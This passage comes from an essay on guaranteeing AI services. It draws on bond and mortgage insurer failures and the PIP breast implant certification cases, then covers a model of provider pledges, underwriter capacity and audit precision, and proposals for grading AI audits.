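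Holders of these policies waited until September 2012 for their first payments, which were 25% of each approved claim. By the end of 2013 the account had paid $1.38 billion on $5.29 billion of approved claims, or about 26%. In 2014 the regulator raised the cash share to 45% and recorded the rest as a debt growing at 5.1% a year. The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's *Second Amended Plan of Rehabilitation* later proposed to settle these debts and pay new claims fully in cash.

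Claimants on another bond insurer, Financial Guaranty Insurance Company (FGIC), have waited longer. Squire Patton Boggs' *The FGIC Rehabilitation Plan and Novation Agreement* (2012) attributes FGIC's losses partly to guarantees of mortgage securities and of credit default swaps, contracts that pay when a borrower defaults. On 24 November 2009, New York's insurance regulator ordered FGIC to suspend all claim payments.

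The rescue plan filed for FGIC in 2012 would initially have paid 15% of each claim (Slavin, *Based on Rehab Plan, FGIC Will Pay 15% on Claims*). FGIC (2018) announced an increase from 33% to 38.5%, and its *Policyholder Information Center* lists the share as 66% from December 2025, which left about a third of each claim unpaid sixteen years after the suspension.

Some FGIC clients did better. According to National Public Finance Guarantee Corporation's *Notice of Novation between FGIC and National*, another insurer took over the liabilities for a listed group of policies when the plan took effect in August 2013. What a client received therefore depended on which policies the rescuers chose to transfer, and nobody could have known that choice when buying the guarantee.

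Several mortgage insurers also failed to pay claims on time to lenders and loan owners, including the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Illinois's regulator ordered Triad Guaranty to pay 60% of each claim in cash from June 2009 and defer the rest. Arizona's regulator took control of PMI in October 2011 and set the initial cash share at 50%. Republic Mortgage Insurance Company also began by paying 50% in cash, in January 2012, but paid its deferred claims in full in 2014.

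The 25-to-1 limit was triggered too late to protect existing clients. Under the New York rule, an insurer above the limit must stop selling new policies, but its old policies remain in force. If an insurer with $20 million of capital and $500 million of liability loses $5 million, its ratio rises from 25 to 1 to about 33 to 1. Stopping sales adds no capital and cuts off income from new clients. Wisconsin's regulator let the mortgage insurer MGIC keep selling above the limit, and MGIC survived. That decision might have made things worse if house prices had kept falling.

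The comparison with AI is strongest on the accumulation of risk. Each bond or mortgage could look sound on its own, but many depended on the same housing market, much as many AI clients depend on one model.

The comparison is weaker on timing. Some of Ambac's obligations stretched over 30 years, so its regulator could ration payments while the investments recovered. A guarantor with one-year contracts could face most of its claims within weeks, and its clients might not survive a long wait for payment. On the other hand, such a guarantor can change its terms every year, while a bond insurer may be committed for decades. Housing has a long price history, but an AI guarantor has far less evidence about how often models fail, so it has less reason to operate anywhere near 25 to 1.

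### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

A certifier can face claims from thousands of people it never promised anything. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and the company went into liquidation. Because there was little to recover from PIP, many women sued TÜV Rheinland, the German organisation that had certified it.

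TÜV Rheinland had carried out the assessment of PIP's quality system and design documents that PIP needed to sell the implants in Europe. It had not tested the silicone in the finished implants. PIP knew when the assessors were coming and hid the evidence.

German and French courts reached different conclusions. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, claimed €40,000 from the certifier TÜV Rheinland. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then dismissed Schmitt's claim. In another case in 2020, the German court accepted that a certifier could in principle owe damages for failing in its duties, and sent the case back to a lower court.

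A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in 2015, France's highest court set aside that reversal in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. A buyer could not have told from the certificate whether a claim based on it would succeed, and even the successful claimants waited years.

In a separate judgment in January 2017, the Toulon court ordered provisional payments of €3,000 each to about 20,000 women, or €60 million. The TÜV Rheinland group could afford this, with revenue of almost €2 billion a year at the time. But by the lowest estimates, about 300,000 women had the implants. Paying each of them €3,000 would cost €900 million, and paying each the €40,000 that Schmitt claimed would cost €12 billion, six times the group's yearly revenue. Claimants also couldn't collect all of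 that revenue, because most of it pays for staff and other costs, and because the defendants were subsidiaries rather than the whole group.

An AI certifier that checks a developer's documents but not the model in use could make the same mistake, and it may also be the only solvent defendant after a disaster. But PIP committed fraud, while an AI developer may not know its model has a defect, and a certifier can often test an AI model directly. PIP also differs slightly from the running example, in which many clients share a defect, because it was a single client that injured many people. EU law on medical devices now requires surprise inspections. Similar inspections would help catch an AI developer that shows assessors a safer model than the one it sells, but they wouldn't find a defect that nobody knows how to test for.

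### How a pledge can reveal a good provider

Patients relied on the PIP certificate mainly as evidence of safety, not as a source of compensation. A promise to pay can also be evidence of safety, if bad providers expect it to cost them more than good providers do. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models when this works.

The providers in the model are professional firms, such as radiology practices, that use AI and sometimes catch its mistakes. Good providers keep their staff skilled enough to catch most of them. Bad providers don't, but their reports look equally fluent, so clients can't tell the two apart. A provider can pledge to pay a client an amount *D* if a mistake gets through and the client can prove it. An insurer, which Bauer calls the underwriter, covers part of the pledge. The model uses four main quantities:

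- *W* is the provider's own capital behind the pledge.
- *K* is the underwriter's capacity, the amount of money it commits to the pledge.
- *λ* is the loading, the underwriter's mark-up on expected claims. If *λ* is 0.25, the premium is 25% higher than expected claims.
- *q* is audit precision, the probability that the underwriter's audit reveals whether the provider is good or bad.

If the provider keeps a fraction *f* of the pledge *D*, and a bad provider's probability of having to pay is higher by *e* on each job, then the bad provider's expected damages on its own share are higher by *e* × *fD*.

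The underwriter covers the other (1 − *f*)*D*. If its audit reveals a bad provider, it charges (1 + *λ*)*e*(1 − *f*)*D* more than it would charge a good one. If the audit reveals nothing, both pay the same premium. Since the audit succeeds with probability *q*, the bad provider's total extra cost is, on average:

Extra cost = *e* × [*fD* + (1 + *λ*)*q*(1 − *f*)*D*]

The provider can't promise more than its own capital, so *fD* is at most *W*. The underwriter can't cover more than its capacity, so (1 − *f*)*D* is at most *K*. Putting in both maximums gives:

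Largest extra cost = *e* × [*W* + (1 + *λ*)*qK*]

This happens when the provider pledges *W* + *K* and keeps the fraction *W*/(*W* + *K*), so that both parties commit all their capital.

The extra cost matters because clients pay more to a provider they believe is good. The pledge separates good providers from bad ones only on jobs where this extra income covers a good provider's cost of offering the pledge but not a bad provider's higher cost. A larger gap between the two costs therefore makes the pledge useful for a wider range of jobs.

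Bauer's illustrative scenario sets *W* at 1.20, *K* at 1.80 and *λ* at 0.25. The AI fails on 25% of jobs, and clients can prove 60% of uncaught failures. Good providers catch 83.8% of failures and bad ones catch 17.3%. These rates make *e* about 0.10. The last column treats the units as millions of dollars.

| Audit precision *q* | *W* + (1 + *λ*)*qK* | Bad provider's extra cost per job |
|---|---|---|
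| 0 | 1.20 | $120,000 |
| 0.45 | 2.21 | $221,000 |
| 1 | 3.45 | $344,000 |

The pledge is $3 million in all three rows, but the pledge in the last row separates good providers from bad over a range almost three times as wide as the one in the first. A client that looked only at the amount would miss this difference.

Without an audit, extra insurance doesn't widen that range. If the underwriter's capacity grew tenfold to $18 million, the provider could pledge $19.2 million, but the value of the formula would still be 1.20, because every additional dollar would come from an underwriter that charged good and bad providers the same.

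### When the whole profession pays one price

Unaudited insurance can still change which jobs a pledge is useful for. Under *group rating*, which Bauer calls class rating, an underwriter that knows nothing about a particular provider charges a premium based on the average for the profession, so good providers pay too much and bad ones too little.

As capacity grows, this overpayment grows too, and a good provider needs a larger job to justify the cost of the pledge. With no audit, raising *K* from 1.80 to 100 increases the largest job on which a pledge can separate providers from 2.02 to 52.55. But each pledge still covers an equally wide range of job sizes, and the largest pledges no longer suit small jobs. If the underwriter instead bases its price only on providers that offer pledges, and only good ones do, the largest such job is 5.67.

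Group rating also takes away much of a good provider's reward. In the scenario, a good provider keeps 49% of the gain from its pledge if the underwriter doesn't audit, and 97% if the audit always works. Insurance can therefore give a provider less reason to maintain its staff's skills, especially if the insurer doesn't check them.

The underwriter in the model has no reason of its own to audit. An audit costs money and, under group rating, removes the overpayments that the underwriter was collecting. Weil's case for insurers as verifiers assumes that they will want to know which clients are risky. Bauer's result depends on the assumption that the premium covers average claims whether or not the underwriter audits, which makes that knowledge less valuable. In a competitive market, an insurer might audit to attract good providers with lower prices, but a buyer should check whether this happens.

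The model has other limits. A pledge that could separate good providers from bad may still go unused, because all providers may prefer not to offer one. Publishing audit results can also make the pledge unnecessary as a signal, because clients learn directly which providers are good. Providers then gain less from offering it, but an injured client would still want the compensation.

### Why buyers must check both the money and the assessment

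In Bauer's model, failures are independent from job to job, and *W* and *K* are amounts clients can collect. A shared failure threatens *K* because an underwriter may have committed the same money to many providers. The scenario values are illustrative, not estimates. If clients could collect only 20 cents of each dollar the underwriter promised, *K* would effectively fall from 1.80 to 0.36. The credible pledge would shrink from 3.00 to 1.56, and even a perfect audit would give a value of 1.65 instead of 3.45.

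Shared models can also reduce *q*. Bauer notes that an underwriter that audits with the same models the provider uses in its work may have the same blind spots.

Capital also protects clients differently from assessment, because it pays for harm rather than making it less likely. In the running example, there is a 1% yearly chance that a shared failure hits half the clients and costs each $1 million. A guarantor with enough capital but no safety test covers a client's financial losses in full, but leaves a 0.5% yearly chance that the client's system causes harm. A guarantor that pays only 20 cents on the dollar, but whose test halves the chance of the failure, leaves the client with an average unpaid loss of $2,000 a year and a 0.25% yearly chance of harm. A software company might prefer the first guarantor, but a hospital might reasonably prefer the second because compensation can't undo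 an injury to a patient.

Capital is easier to check than the quality of an assessment. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The first is the best current practice. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, gives auditors more non-public information and relies less on the company's own statements. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, so auditors of AI companies today can't guarantee that they would catch a deception like PIP's.

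They also want audit reports to state their assumptions and expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with developers, and a separate body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

Such a body could test an assessor's precision directly by giving it 20 systems, ten of them with known defects, without revealing which ten. An assessor that found nine of the ten but wrongly rejected five sound systems would be much less useful than its detection rate suggests, so the body should publish both the detection rate and the false rejection rate. The test should also include defects that the assessor's standard tests don't cover.
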